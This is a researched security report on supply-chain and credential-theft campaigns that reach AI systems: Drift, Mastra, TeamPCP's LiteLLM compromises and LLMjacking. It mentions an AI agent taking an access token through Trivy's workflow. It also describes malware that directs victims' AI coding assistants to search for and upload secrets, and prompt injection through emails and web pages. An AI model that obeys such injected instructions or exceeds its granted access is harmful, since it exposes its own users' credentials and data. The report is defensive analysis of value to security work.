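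### What each compromised system is worth

An attacker who steals access to a simple chatbot gets free answers and perhaps a record of someone's conversations. An AI agent with access to email, customer records and code is worth far more, because whoever controls it can use its permissions. Its keys also give access to other systems, which is why thieves now search coding assistants' files for them. An agent also acts on what it reads, so a prompt injection in an email or web page may let an attacker use its permissions without stealing any keys.

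A theft in August 2025 shows how much one chat agent's connections can expose. Salesloft's Drift, which powers AI chatbots on corporate websites, connects to other services, including Salesforce, where companies keep their customer records. The connections use OAuth tokens, digital keys that let one program into another without a password. *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client note from the law firm McDermott, reports that Salesloft confirmed intruders got into its development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens.

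Google's researchers found that the thieves used them from 8 August until at least 18 August to take data from Salesforce customers. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. According to Wiz, a cloud security company, the thieves also got into a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes connected to Drift. Google confirmed in a warning described by Krebs on Security (2025) that the thieves didn't need a flaw in Salesforce itself.

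With one theft of tokens, the thieves could thus reach hundreds of organisations without breaking into each one separately. Google's figure counts organisations that might have lost data, so the number that did may be lower. The value of each victim to the thieves is also unclear, although McDermott reports that some victims believe the thieves wanted customer contact and support details for later attacks. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the thieves tampered with the AI. They wanted its access to other systems, and a widely connected program without any AI might have served them just as well.

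Official use raises v differently, because a wrong answer can influence what a government does. TechRadar's *It almost started a war* reports that more than 1.3 million US defence personnel used GenAI.mil, a Pentagon service, within five months, and sent it tens of millions of prompts. Under its AI strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon aims to give leading American models to all three million of its civilian and military staff, including those who handle secrets. CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* describes hints in an internal memo that the Pentagon was using Anthropic's AI in work on nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. The Pentagon, in a dispute with Anthropic, wanted the company's technology out of military operations but allowed six months for this, which suggests that even a determined customer may need a long time to stop using a model.

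Many users do not check every answer an AI system gives them, which gives an attacker more chance to influence their decisions. Defense One (2026) reports on research at Wharton, an American business school, which found that people using AI models spend less and less time checking the results and rely on the AI's judgement even when they know it is wrong.

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, one wrong answer from a chatbot nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. No attacker caused the error. CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) broke the story, and Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* retells it in detail. A special operations analyst asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and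 wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Aircraft were already in the air when officials checked the report more closely, found the mistake and called off the operation.

CNN's account rests on four anonymous sources, according to NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China*, and the Pentagon did not comment. If the account is right, a chatbot's mistake can come close to causing an armed operation. That would not show that an enemy could cause such a mistake on purpose. The enemy would have to know what material the chatbot was drawing on, plant something false there and rely on nobody checking in time.

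Officials checked in this case but may not always do so. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before and the US military had no standard, joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes when it selects targets. It is unclear whether the analyst used a commercial chatbot or a government one. A former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", so the difference may be small. If so, a flaw in a popular commercial model might also exist in secret government systems, where each compromised system is worth much more to an attacker.

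### How popularity can protect

Popular products also get more attention from defenders. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier on Security, 2010), Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote *CyberInsecurity*, argued that one operating system locked down by experts is far more secure than two set up by less expert administrators. He also doubted that a second system adds much diversity. Potatoes are diverse because there are hundreds of varieties, he wrote, and by that standard "two is little better than one".

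In the formula, better protection lowers p and raises C and q. It cancels out the advantage of a large N only if it improves quickly enough as the number of users grows. In the invented example, every system in reach is worth $5 to the attacker. To deter that attacker, the defenders of a component with a million users must raise the attacker's costs and expected punishment above $5 million, ten times the original $500,000, or cut p to less than a tenth of its original value. A large provider may well manage this, since it has more customers to pay for security.

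How much wide use helps an attacker also depends on the kind of attack. The US Air Force considered this when it planned to give all its new desktop computers virtually the same software. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) reports the conclusions of a workshop of experts. A single, carefully chosen set-up protects well against attacks that exploit administrators' mistakes, which the experts thought were the most common kind. But it makes attacks that exploit a flaw in the program itself more damaging, because every copy has the flaw. The experts thought that a hostile state would probably not bother with these subtler attacks while obvious ones worked. An organisation that fixes its administrators' mistakes should therefore expect attackers to start looking for flaws in the programs.

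Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, recommend combining a monoculture with automated diversity, small random changes to each copy of a program that make an attack on one copy fail on others. It is not obvious how to do the same for an AI model. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested small models that read handwritten digits and found that models differing only in their random starting values shared more weaknesses than models with different designs and training. A provider would therefore have to build several different models, which is much more expensive than randomly changing copies of a program.

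Attackers can also avoid a well-defended product by attacking something connected to it, as the Drift thieves did. Adding defenders does not help much if they all miss the same things. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers AI models that write software, look for its flaws and test it. If similar models do all three jobs, the others tend to miss the flaws that one tends to introduce.

Another advantage of a shared system is that its provider can repair it for everyone at once. Similarly, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that discrimination in hiring may be easier to detect and remove if every employer uses the same algorithm, because the results depend directly on one ranking. They conclude that monoculture is less harmful than its critics suppose, but their argument is mainly about hiring, where nobody is trying to break the algorithm.

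In the Drift case, Salesloft's central fix came late. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Data Theft Campaign Targets Salesforce via Salesloft App* reports that Salesloft announced on 20 August that it had cut the connections between Drift and Salesforce. This was 12 days after the theft began, and the main period of theft that Google identified was already over. Salesloft did not mention the stolen tokens in its alert, and customers learned of them from Google on 26 August. Decipher's *UNC6395 Expands Data Theft Campaign to Email OAuth Tokens* (2025) then reported that Google had found thefts through Drift's other connections and was advising customers to treat all their Drift tokens as compromised.

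A repair limits further losses but does not recover stolen data. A provider also cannot repair copies of a downloadable model that people run on their own machines. If an attacker wants to stop people from using a service, a provider that disconnects everyone for safety may help the attacker.

The more widely an attacker uses an exploit, the more likely somebody is to notice. Suppose each victim independently has a 1% chance of discovering the attack and reporting it. After 100 victims, there is a 37% chance that nobody has reported it, but after 700 the chance is below one in a thousand. A thief can respond by taking everything quickly. The Drift thieves seem to have done this, since they had broken in by June at the latest but did most of their known stealing within about ten days in August. A spy can instead attack only a few chosen users, which reaches far fewer victims but is likely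 to go unnoticed for longer. Discovering an attack does not necessarily identify the attacker. When Google issued its warning, it was tracking the Drift thieves as UNC6395 but did not know who they were.

The formula also leaves out the harm an attacker does to its own side, which is one reason for states to avoid sabotaging AI they use themselves. This harm can grow with N, just as the gain does. American and Chinese models have become more closely related. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues note that DeepSeek trained versions of Qwen and Llama, a model from the American company Meta, on answers from its R1 model. Other people have trained models from five developers on answers attributed to Claude. A state's method for breaking a rival's model might therefore also work on the state's own model. The researchers tested both text that gets language models to answer harmful requests and altered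 images that make small models misread digits, but they did not test whether a backdoor or other sabotage would spread in the same way.

An attacker's own reliance on a widely used AI does little to discourage theft, however, because stealing a company's access tokens can leave the AI working normally for everyone, including the thief.

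## North Korea and the Mastra software packages, June 2026

Mastra is a free, open-source framework for building AI agents. SecurityWeek's *North Korean Hackers Blamed for Mastra NPM Supply Chain Attack* says it connects to the major AI models, outside tools and cloud services. In June 2026 attackers, whom Microsoft identified as the North Korean group Sapphire Sleet, used Mastra's packages to spread malware. Several security companies independently examined the malicious packages and agreed on the main facts.

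### Why attackers tamper with packages

A package is a bundle of ready-made code that developers download from a public store called a registry. Mastra's developers publish their packages on npm, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Attributes Mastra AI Supply Chain Attack to North Korea* describes as the world's largest collection of shared JavaScript code. Most packages depend on others. When a developer installs one, the npm program also downloads its dependencies, and their dependencies in turn, so the developer may receive code from hundreds of strangers. *Defending against supply chain attacks like Chalk/Debug and the Shai-Hulud worm*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, warns that tampering with one package can automatically affect thousands of other systems.

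A package can also include a small program that runs during installation. Legitimate packages use this to set themselves up, but malware can use it to start before the developer has opened the package.

Machines that install packages are valuable targets for attackers. *Mastra npm Supply Chain Attack, What easy-day-js Did and How to Respond*, an article by the security company Penligent, lists what developers' computers often hold, including credentials for source code, cloud services, databases and AI models. Corneci (2026), in *A Forgotten Contributor Account Compromised the Entire Mastra npm Package Scope*, says that machines that install Mastra are especially likely to hold keys to AI models because Mastra is a tool for building agents. Companies also install packages on build servers, which assemble and test software automatically. Some of these servers have permission to publish the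 company's own software, so an attacker who controls one may be able to infect the company's customers too.

### From one account to more than 140 packages

The attackers first took over the npm account of a Mastra maintainer, someone with permission to publish its packages. Sources disagree about who this was. Corneci describes a former contributor who published early versions in late 2024 and early 2025 and whose access Mastra never revoked. SafeDep, another security company, also describes a former contributor, whose account had been dormant for about 16 months. But according to Penligent's summary, Mastra's own incident report says the maintainer was a current employee. It says the employee received a message from a hijacked LinkedIn account and clicked a suspicious link during a call.

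Mastra is probably right about this, since it knows whom it employs, while the registry's history shows only when an account last published. Mastra also made the embarrassing admission that, although it required maintainers to confirm their identity with a second factor, its settings let anyone with a publishing token skip that step. In both versions, one account could publish packages across the whole Mastra collection.

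At 07:05 UTC on 16 June, the attackers published a package called easy-day-js. It was a harmless copy of dayjs, a library for handling dates that developers download 57 million times a week. At 01:01 the next morning, they published a second version, which contained malware. Mastra says they began using the stolen token to publish new versions of Mastra packages at 01:12. These versions contained Mastra's usual code, but each added easy-day-js as a dependency.

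The harmless first version helped to hide the attack. The Mastra packages named that version but also accepted newer ones, so npm fetched the malicious update. A reviewer who checked only the named version would have found nothing wrong. The attackers also had not changed Mastra's public source code, so inspecting it would not have revealed the attack either.

Installing Mastra started the malware. Microsoft reports that the malware turned off a check on the identity of the servers it contacted, downloaded a second program, ran it out of the user's sight and deleted itself. The second program set itself to start whenever the user logged in, on Windows, macOS or Linux, so uninstalling Mastra would not have removed it.

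### Why the counts differ

Published counts of the packages range from Wiz's 116 to the 145 in The Hacker News' *145 Mastra npm Packages Compromised via Hijacked Contributor Account* (2026). JFrog, which sells tools for managing packages, gives 143 or 144. Socket's *140+ Mastra npm Packages Compromised in Coordinated Supply Chain Attack* gives no exact number. Penligent compared several of the counts and found that they measure different things.

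| Count | Whose figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 116 | Mastra | Malicious packages published with the stolen token |
| 131 | Mastra's first repair | Packages that Mastra prepared to publish again in clean versions |
| More than 140 | Microsoft | Affected Mastra packages, without an exact total |
| 141 | Socket's technical article | Malicious versions that Socket found by searching the whole collection |
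| 144 | JFrog | 143 Mastra packages plus easy-day-js itself |
| 145 | Socket's campaign page | Separate packages listed when Penligent checked the page |

The figure of 131 describes repair work rather than the number of malicious packages. Some of the remaining difference may come from timing. Wiz counted 116 packages published over 27 minutes. Makari's *Over 140 Popular Mastra npm Packages Hit by Supply Chain Attack* counted 141 over 45 minutes, and SafeDep counted 143 over 84 minutes. The count rises with the length of the period, which suggests that the lower figures leave out packages published towards the end.

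Download figures vary even more. Makari gives 918,000 downloads a week for Mastra's core package. For all the affected packages, SecurityWeek gives about 8 million a week, which roughly agrees with Wiz's 28 million a month and the more than 30 million a month in Chainguard's *@mastra npm scope takeover*. *Mastra npm Supply Chain Attack* (Likhith, 2026) puts the combined total at just over 1.1 million a week. That is little more than the figure for the core package alone, so it probably covers only some of the packages.

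None of these figures is a count of victims. At 8 million a week, there would have been about 270,000 downloads in the five and three-quarter hours between the first malicious Mastra package and the end of Mastra's clean-up. The number of infected machines is probably far lower, because one installation can download several Mastra packages and, as Corneci points out, projects that had specified exact versions would have kept receiving clean ones. In terms of the payoff formula, the attackers reached a very large N but only a small p.

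### What the attackers wanted

The second program looked for 166 cryptocurrency wallet add-ons in the Chrome, Edge and Brave browsers. It also recorded the user's name, the installed applications, the running programs and the browsing history. Microsoft says the list of applications would help the attackers find valuable targets and see what security software those targets had. The program then repeatedly checked the attackers' server for instructions.

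The code that JFrog recovered checked which wallets a victim had but did not itself take wallet files, passwords or cookies, although several companies called the program a cryptocurrency stealer. The code could also download and run anything the attackers sent. The first infection therefore seems to have been a way to sort victims, with any theft to follow on the machines that looked worth the effort. This would make sense for an attacker who expects thousands of infections but has only a few people to exploit them.

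Other evidence besides the wallets suggests that the attackers wanted money rather than AI. Microsoft reports no tampering with any model, and its description of the malware mentions no search for weights, training data or the instructions that companies write for their agents. The group's earlier targets also suggest a financial motive. Amazon's security researchers blame it for attacks on debug, chalk and Axios, three popular packages that are not specific to AI. AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* describes these attacks as part of a financially motivated pattern.

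Microsoft's list of security alerts associated with the second program includes one for possible reconnaissance of AI tools, which is a small hint of interest in AI. Microsoft does not explain what triggers this alert. The program may have looked for AI software, but a more general search of the machine could also have triggered it.

The attackers may have wanted more than money, because the same access is useful for spying. Someone who can run any program on a developer's machine can copy source code, read private messages or use the developer's keys to get into the company's cloud systems. On a build server, the intruder could change an AI agent before the company released it, which would be a much more direct attack on AI than anything Microsoft describes. Microsoft (2026) says in its analysis of the Axios attack that Sapphire Sleet also seeks technology and intellectual property, though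 only in connection with cryptocurrency trading and blockchains.

The programs that the attackers later sent to chosen victims would be the best evidence of their purpose, but the server that had supplied the second program was no longer available by the time JFrog published its analysis. Microsoft did see some of what followed. On what it calls "high-value targets", the attackers installed another remote-access program, set Microsoft's antivirus software to ignore one of the main Windows folders and gave themselves the highest level of control over the machine. These steps gave them lasting access, which would be useful for either theft or espionage.

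### Sapphire Sleet's record

Microsoft says Sapphire Sleet has been active since at least March 2020 and mainly attacks cryptocurrency, blockchain and venture capital companies. It often approaches people on LinkedIn, then sends them links to malicious files or fake video meetings. Mastra described a LinkedIn message followed by a call, which fits this pattern. Mastra also connected the message with similar approaches to maintainers of other well-known projects, so the group may have tried many people and attacked Mastra because one of its employees was deceived.

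The group seems to have developed its package attacks over more than a year. Amazon's researchers trace them to March 2025, when the group hid malware in a package called typo-crypto. Few people downloaded the package, and the malware ran only when the package received a particular input. The researchers think this was a test. In September 2025 the group deceived a maintainer and published malicious versions of the packages debug and chalk.

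The attack on Axios came on 31 March 2026. Axios is a library that programs use to send requests over the web, and developers download it more than 70 million times a week by Microsoft's count, or more than 100 million by Amazon's. It was very similar to the Mastra attack:

| | Axios | Mastra |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | The attackers deceived a maintainer | The attackers took over a maintainer's account, by deception according to Mastra |
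| Packages republished | Two versions of one package | More than 140 packages |
| Malicious dependency | A fake encryption library, harmless in its first version | A fake date library, harmless in its first version |
| Original source code | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Result | Remote-access program for Windows, macOS or Linux | Remote-access program for Windows, macOS or Linux |

Corneci noticed the similarity before Microsoft had named anyone but declined to say who was responsible. Similarity alone would be weak evidence, because Microsoft had published a detailed description of the Axios attack on 1 April, and anyone could have used it to copy the attack. The description included the file name and start-up entry that the remote-access program used on Windows in both attacks.

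Microsoft's main evidence is that the servers and remote-access program match those from the group's earlier operations. This is harder to imitate, because an impostor could copy the program but would have trouble gaining access to the servers. But Microsoft does not identify those operations, so outsiders cannot easily check the match.

The attribution of the Axios attack has broader support than that of the Mastra attack. Microsoft and Amazon blame the group for Axios, and SecurityWeek reports that Google blames the overlapping cluster UNC1069. Amazon has only medium confidence in its attribution, which covers typo-crypto, debug, chalk and Axios, and it does not discuss Mastra. SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine repeat Microsoft's attribution of the Mastra attack without adding evidence.

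### Skill, neglect and speed

Much of the Mastra attack required little technical skill. Copying a public date library is easy, and a simple script can republish a hundred packages in half an hour. Deceiving the maintainer took social skill and patience. Mastra's settings then allowed the stolen token to publish any package in the collection without a second factor. Mastra's normal releases carried a digital record proving they came from its automated publishing system, but Corneci reports that Mastra did not require this record, so releases without it went through.

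The malware was harder to build because it had to work on three operating systems, survive a restart and hide from security software. On Windows, it ran some of its code only in memory, leaving no file to find. Writing it took competent programmers but no knowledge of how AI models work. Criminals have used the same general method against AI software, so a government's resources are useful for such an attack but not essential.

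Defenders noticed the attack within hours. Microsoft's systems recorded the malicious version of easy-day-js six minutes after its release, but this does not show that they had recognised it as malware. Microsoft detected the attack from the way the attackers had published Mastra's main package. The automated system had published earlier versions, but a person using an anonymous email service published this one, and it had a new dependency without any matching change in the source code.

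Mastra learned of the attack at about 03:45 UTC, two and a half hours after the first malicious package appeared. It temporarily lost access to some of its own packages, but by 06:57 it had removed 110 of the 116 malicious versions it identified and marked the other six as unsafe. JFrog, which sells a tool that blocks very new packages, says that customers who used it this way avoided the attack entirely because researchers had flagged all the malicious versions in less than a day. The reasoning is sound. A company that waits a day or two before installing updates gives others time to discover malware first, but it also gets urgent security fixes later.

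A malicious update can reach people who install updates at once even if it is available for only a few hours. Amazon's researchers cite an estimate by Wiz that the malicious versions of debug and chalk affected roughly one in ten cloud environments within two hours, less time than Mastra took to learn that it had a problem. The harm done by the Mastra attack is much less clear. Microsoft refers to high-value targets, so the operators went back to at least some of the infected machines, but it does not say how many there were, who owned them or whether the owners lost any money.

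## TeamPCP and the trade in stolen AI access

In March 2026, three months before the attack on Mastra, the criminal group TeamPCP used much the same method against the AI gateway LiteLLM. The group wanted credentials and stole them in bulk from software developers. Google, which also calls the group UNC6780, reports that TeamPCP made money from the stolen credentials by partnering with ransomware and extortion gangs. Credentials for AI services also let whoever holds them run expensive models and charge the usage to the owner's account.

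### How one theft led to the next

The campaign started with Trivy, Aqua Security's popular free program for checking software for known flaws. OpenSourceMalware's *TeamPCP supply chain campaign* dates the first theft to 27 February, when an AI agent exploited a weakness in Trivy's automated workflow and took an access token. Aqua disclosed the problem on 1 March and then replaced its credentials, but this took a few days and the company did not cancel all the old ones at once. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) reports Aqua's explanation that the attacker could have used a token that still worked to steal the new credentials.

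On 19 March TeamPCP published a poisoned version of Trivy. OpenSourceMalware traces how the thefts then led to one another:

| Date in March | Target | How the attackers got in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | Trivy | Credentials that survived Aqua's incomplete replacement |
| 20–22 | Packages on npm | Publishing tokens that the poisoned Trivy had collected |
| 23–24 | Tools from Checkmarx, another security company | Credentials from earlier thefts |
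| 24 | LiteLLM | A publishing token from LiteLLM's build system, which ran the poisoned Trivy |
| 27 | A software library from the communications company Telnyx | Not known, but the malware used the same encryption key as in the LiteLLM attack |

Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links the same attacks into one campaign. In ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*, a researcher at the security company Endor Labs says the attackers deliberately targeted tools that run in places likely to contain valuable credentials.

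Wiz's *Three's a Crowd* describes LiteLLM as a universal translator. A company's software sends requests in one standard format, and LiteLLM converts them for any of more than 100 models. The company can then change models without rewriting its software, but it often gives LiteLLM an API key for each provider it uses. Wiz found LiteLLM in 36% of the cloud environments it examined, and ITPro reports more than 95 million downloads a month.

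TeamPCP published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on 24 March. The second ran whenever the programming language Python started on a computer where it was installed, even if nobody was using LiteLLM. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise*, the malware collected cloud credentials, database passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and records of the commands users had typed. It also tried to spread to connected machines and installed a program that let the attackers return. Callum McMahon, a research scientist at the company FutureSearch, raised the alarm after the malware severely disrupted his computer.

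A gateway like LiteLLM also passes questions and answers between a company and its AI models. An attacker who controlled the gateway could try to read or alter them, which would be a much more direct attack on AI. The accounts of the March attack describe only credential theft and attempts to spread.

### How much the group took

Part of what TeamPCP stole came to light in August. Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the security company Hudson Rock obtained an archive of 433,909 files. Hudson Rock connected 118,829 records to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Amazon's cloud business, Samsung and Cisco. Screenshots show keys to AI services among the cloud and business credentials. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont said several affected organisations had confirmed the data was real.

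| Source | Organisations | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Hudson Rock | 2,488 | Corporate domains that it could connect to files in the archive |
| CloudSEK | More than 2,500 | Organisations whose credentials were potentially exposed |
| Australian Federal Police | More than 1,000 | Organisations compromised in the whole campaign |

CloudSEK's *TeamPCP Campaign Timeline* (2026) counts about 434,000 potentially exposed build systems. This is so close to Hudson Rock's number of files that both companies probably examined copies of the same material. Their agreement is therefore not strong independent confirmation. CloudSEK stressed that it was counting exposure, not confirmed breaches, which may explain why the police figure is lower even though it covers more attacks.

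Some of the files probably came from other poisoned tools. Hudson Rock's co-founder, Alon Gal, attributed the whole collection to a roughly 40-minute period when LiteLLM was compromised. At 95 million downloads a month, LiteLLM would get about 88,000 downloads in that time, and not all of them would be the newest version. Either a typical installation produced at least five files, or Trivy and the other tools supplied many of the files.

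A stolen credential is useful only until its owner cancels it. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack* reports that a researcher found some of the stolen keys still working nearly five months after the theft. Their owners may not have known to cancel them. Hudson Rock says many of the files contain passwords and keys but no company name, email address or server name to identify the owner.

### How TeamPCP made money

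Wiz found that the attackers began checking stolen credentials and exploring the accounts those credentials unlocked within as little as 24 hours (cited in Williams, *AI Autopsy*, 2026). In *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026), the FBI says that the group worked with other criminals, published victims' names on a website and threatened to release their data. The FBI warns that affiliated criminals are likely to use the stolen credentials long after the original theft.

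The Mercor breach shows how several groups can be involved in a single case. Mercor hires doctors, lawyers and other specialists to help train AI models for companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor* says Mercor confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies affected by the LiteLLM compromise. A different group, the extortionists Lapsus$, claimed responsibility for the breach and posted what it said were samples of the stolen data, including workplace messages and videos of Mercor's AI systems talking to contractors. Lapsus$ may have obtained its access from TeamPCP, which would fit Google's account of partnerships, but neither group's claims prove that TeamPCP sold it.

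Meta reportedly paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, and other leading AI companies reconsidered theirs. Mercor said it had acted promptly to contain the incident and had hired outside investigators. It did not comment on whether anyone had misused customers' or contractors' data. A supplier like Mercor is attractive to extortionists because it has several AI companies as customers and could lose them all over one breach.

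TeamPCP also tried to recruit other thieves. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that in May it offered $1,000 in cryptocurrency to whoever could carry out the largest package attack using a worm, a self-spreading program, whose code had recently appeared online. Entrants were scored by how often the packages they compromised were downloaded, so in terms of the payoff formula, the group was paying for a large N. The security company Dataminr quotes the group as saying it intended to buy any useful access entrants obtained, so the prize was a cheap way to find suppliers.

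TeamPCP seems to have been loosely organised and not especially skilled. Austin Larsen, an analyst at Google, told KrebsOnSecurity that it was a community of peers rather than a structured gang with one operator. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, said its motives seemed to mix money, disruption, attention and ideology. Aikido's researchers also found that the group used a program that wiped machines in Iran, which would earn it no money. In Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* (2026), Eriksen says the group was dangerous because it was quick to use techniques other people had published.

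Australian police arrested two men, aged 21 and 23, on 26 August 2026 and charged them with a combined 14 offences, which are still allegations. Martin (2026), in *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*, reports that police allege both were principal participants and received cryptocurrency for their work. KrebsOnSecurity identified the younger man as the group's spokesperson and had interviewed him in July. He said that he had stopped committing crimes for TeamPCP just before the LiteLLM attack, that somebody else had taken over, and that he had earned about $20,000 in total. One of the charges against him concerns proceeds of crime worth at least $100,000, which is hard to reconcile with his account unless he handled money for other people.

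The damage was far greater than anything he admits to earning. Police estimate that repairs cost hundreds of millions of dollars worldwide. Even $200 million split among 1,000 organisations would average $200,000 each. An attacker can therefore earn very little per victim while some victims face ruinous costs, because they have to replace every credential the malware might have reached.

The North Korean group that attacked Mastra also used poisoned packages to reach developers' machines, but it made money differently. Its malware looked for cryptocurrency wallets, and its own operators then went back to selected victims. TeamPCP gathered nearly every kind of credential and relied on other criminals to exploit them. Working with other criminals let a small group profit from more victims than it could have handled itself, but it had to share the proceeds. It also makes the damage harder to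 contain, because several gangs may hold copies of the same key.

### How coding assistants became targets

TeamPCP was already attacking developers' computers when AI coding assistants, which hold keys and permissions, became common on them. So it needed no special interest in AI to start attacking the assistants too.

The group's later malware included a worm called Mini Shai-Hulud. It stole developers' credentials and used them to publish infected versions of their packages, which then infected more developers. SOCRadar, a threat intelligence company, says the worm reached more than 170 npm packages, as well as Python packages. The infected packages included some from the French AI company Mistral. Data also leaked from two OpenAI employees' devices.

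The FBI describes a variant called Miasma that steals credentials and poisons configuration files, but it does not say which programs the files belong to. If they include a coding assistant's settings, starting the assistant could run malware, as in the Claude Code case. A developer who removes an infected package but leaves the altered file may still be at risk.

TeamPCP also attacked code editors. Sophos' *GitHub internal repositories breached* describes a poisoned extension for Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, that stole access tokens from the computer of an employee at GitHub, the code-sharing site. The attackers used the stolen credentials to copy about 3,800 of GitHub's internal code collections, which they offered for sale. GitHub said it did not believe customers' code was affected. Extensions for AI agents carry much the same risk as those for editors, because users install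 both for convenience and give them wide access.

Other criminals have attacked AI agents through their extensions. In February 2026, researchers at VirusTotal, a Google service that scans files for malware, reported malicious "skills" for OpenClaw, a popular AI agent. A skill is a package that teaches an agent to do a task, and these contained hidden code. Google says OpenClaw has so much access to a user's system that a malicious skill could download more programs or steal data. OpenClaw's skill marketplace now scans every skill published there.

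Malware can also use an AI assistant as a search tool. In the "s1ngularity" attack of August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software. The malware prompted AI tools already installed on victims' computers to look for secrets. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra describe a program called QUIETVAULT whose behaviour matches this. It steals GitHub and npm tokens, prompts the victim's AI tools to search for other secrets, and uploads what they find to a public GitHub page.

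Searching with an AI tool saves the attacker some work. The tool can recognise a password in somebody's notes, which an ordinary password-stealing program may miss because it looks for particular file names or patterns. The search may also be harder to notice, because coding assistants normally read files.

CrowdStrike has reported that attackers misused AI tools at more than 90 organisations. Many of these may be victims of the Nx attack, which used a similar method, but the similarity does not establish that CrowdStrike counted them.

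Some news reports blame TeamPCP for the Shai-Hulud worm, which attacked more than 180 npm packages in September 2025. Eriksen says there is no sign that TeamPCP was involved in the Nx attack or the original worm, and that the group copied the worm later. Such copying would be typical of the group, and it means that the 2025 attacks reveal little about what TeamPCP could do by itself.

### Running models at someone else's expense

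"LLMjacking" means running AI models on somebody else's account without permission. The name comes from "large language model", the kind of model behind chatbots. Some thieves use the stolen access themselves, while others, as SC Media explains, sell it.

A second compromise of LiteLLM, in October 2026, shows how directly a package attack can lead to stolen AI access. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that LiteLLM accidentally published a master key to one of its internal tools in May, then removed the file but did not cancel the key. An attacker used the key to take control of LiteLLM's code and publish a malicious version, which people downloaded about 49,000 times in roughly two hours. Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) says the malware stole cloud credentials and keys to AI providers.

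Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models each account could use. Wiz said this matched the usual pattern of LLMjacking. It is stronger evidence that the attacker wanted AI access than anything reported about the March attack, which is known to have led mostly to ordinary intrusion and extortion. Nobody has identified the October attacker. The two Australian suspects had been under arrest for almost two months, but other members of TeamPCP, or someone unconnected to it, could have been responsible. No organisation has publicly confirmed a breach through the October version.

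A worked example shows why stolen access is worth selling. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. Suppose a model costs $5 for every million tokens it reads and $25 for every million it writes, which was Anthropic's price for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. A request with 2,000 tokens of input and 500 of output then costs:

2,000 × $5/1,000,000 + 500 × $25/1,000,000 = $0.0225

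Now suppose a thief sells access to one stolen account at 30% of the normal price, and customers send one such request every second. In a day they send 86,400 requests. If the owner takes three days to cancel the key, the results are:

| | One day | Three days |
|---|---|---|
| Bill to the account's owner | $1,944 | $5,832 |
| Thief's revenue | $583 | $1,750 |
| Customers' saving on the normal price | $1,361 | $4,082 |

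The thief pays nothing for the computing, so nearly all the revenue is profit once the thief has the key. The owner loses more than three times what the thief gains. In the payoff formula, the value v of one working key would be about $1,750, plus $583 for each further day before the owner cancelled it. These figures depend heavily on the assumed discount and demand, and are proportional to the model's price.

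Thieves can also use an account much faster. CrowdStrike has described a case with nearly 200,000 model requests in two minutes. At the price in the example, that would cost about $4,500, more than two days of the steadier use would. A spending limit would stop such a burst, but an alert that somebody reads the next morning would come too late. Sudden heavy use is easy to notice, though, so the stolen key may not work for long.

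Attackers can find many keys to steal. Google has reported finding a server with more than 23,800 harvested secrets, though the count does not show how many still worked or gave access to AI. Some owners publish their keys by mistake. SC Media reports that researchers found roughly 12,000 working keys and passwords in Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages that developers use to train language models.

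Others published keys that were harmless at the time. Leon explains in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* that Google had told developers for over a decade that the keys for services such as Maps were not secret. When Google introduced its Gemini models, some of those keys began to give access to them too. Leon's company, Truffle Security, scanned millions of websites and found nearly 3,000 such keys. Anyone who copied one could run up charges on the owner's account and might be able to read the owner's uploaded files.

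With so many keys available, getting them is probably easier than finding customers and keeping the service running when owners cancel their keys. Google's May report lists freely available programs that combine many AI accounts behind one connection, so that a user does not notice when one account stops working. The programs have legitimate uses, but they can also help criminals resell access and hide individual customers from an AI company's safety monitoring.

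Besides a low price, a stolen account can let a customer avoid a ban and leave the owner to answer for any misuse. Google saw one Chinese-linked group, which attacks governments in South and South-East Asia, use these programs to pool accounts for several companies' models. Another Chinese-linked group tried a script that registers paid accounts and cancels them immediately. Both cases show state-linked operators seeking the cheap, anonymous access that criminals sell, though neither shows a state buying stolen keys. Demand may grow further. Google reported in November that attackers were increasingly using autonomous systems of several AI agents, and such systems can make many requests for each task.

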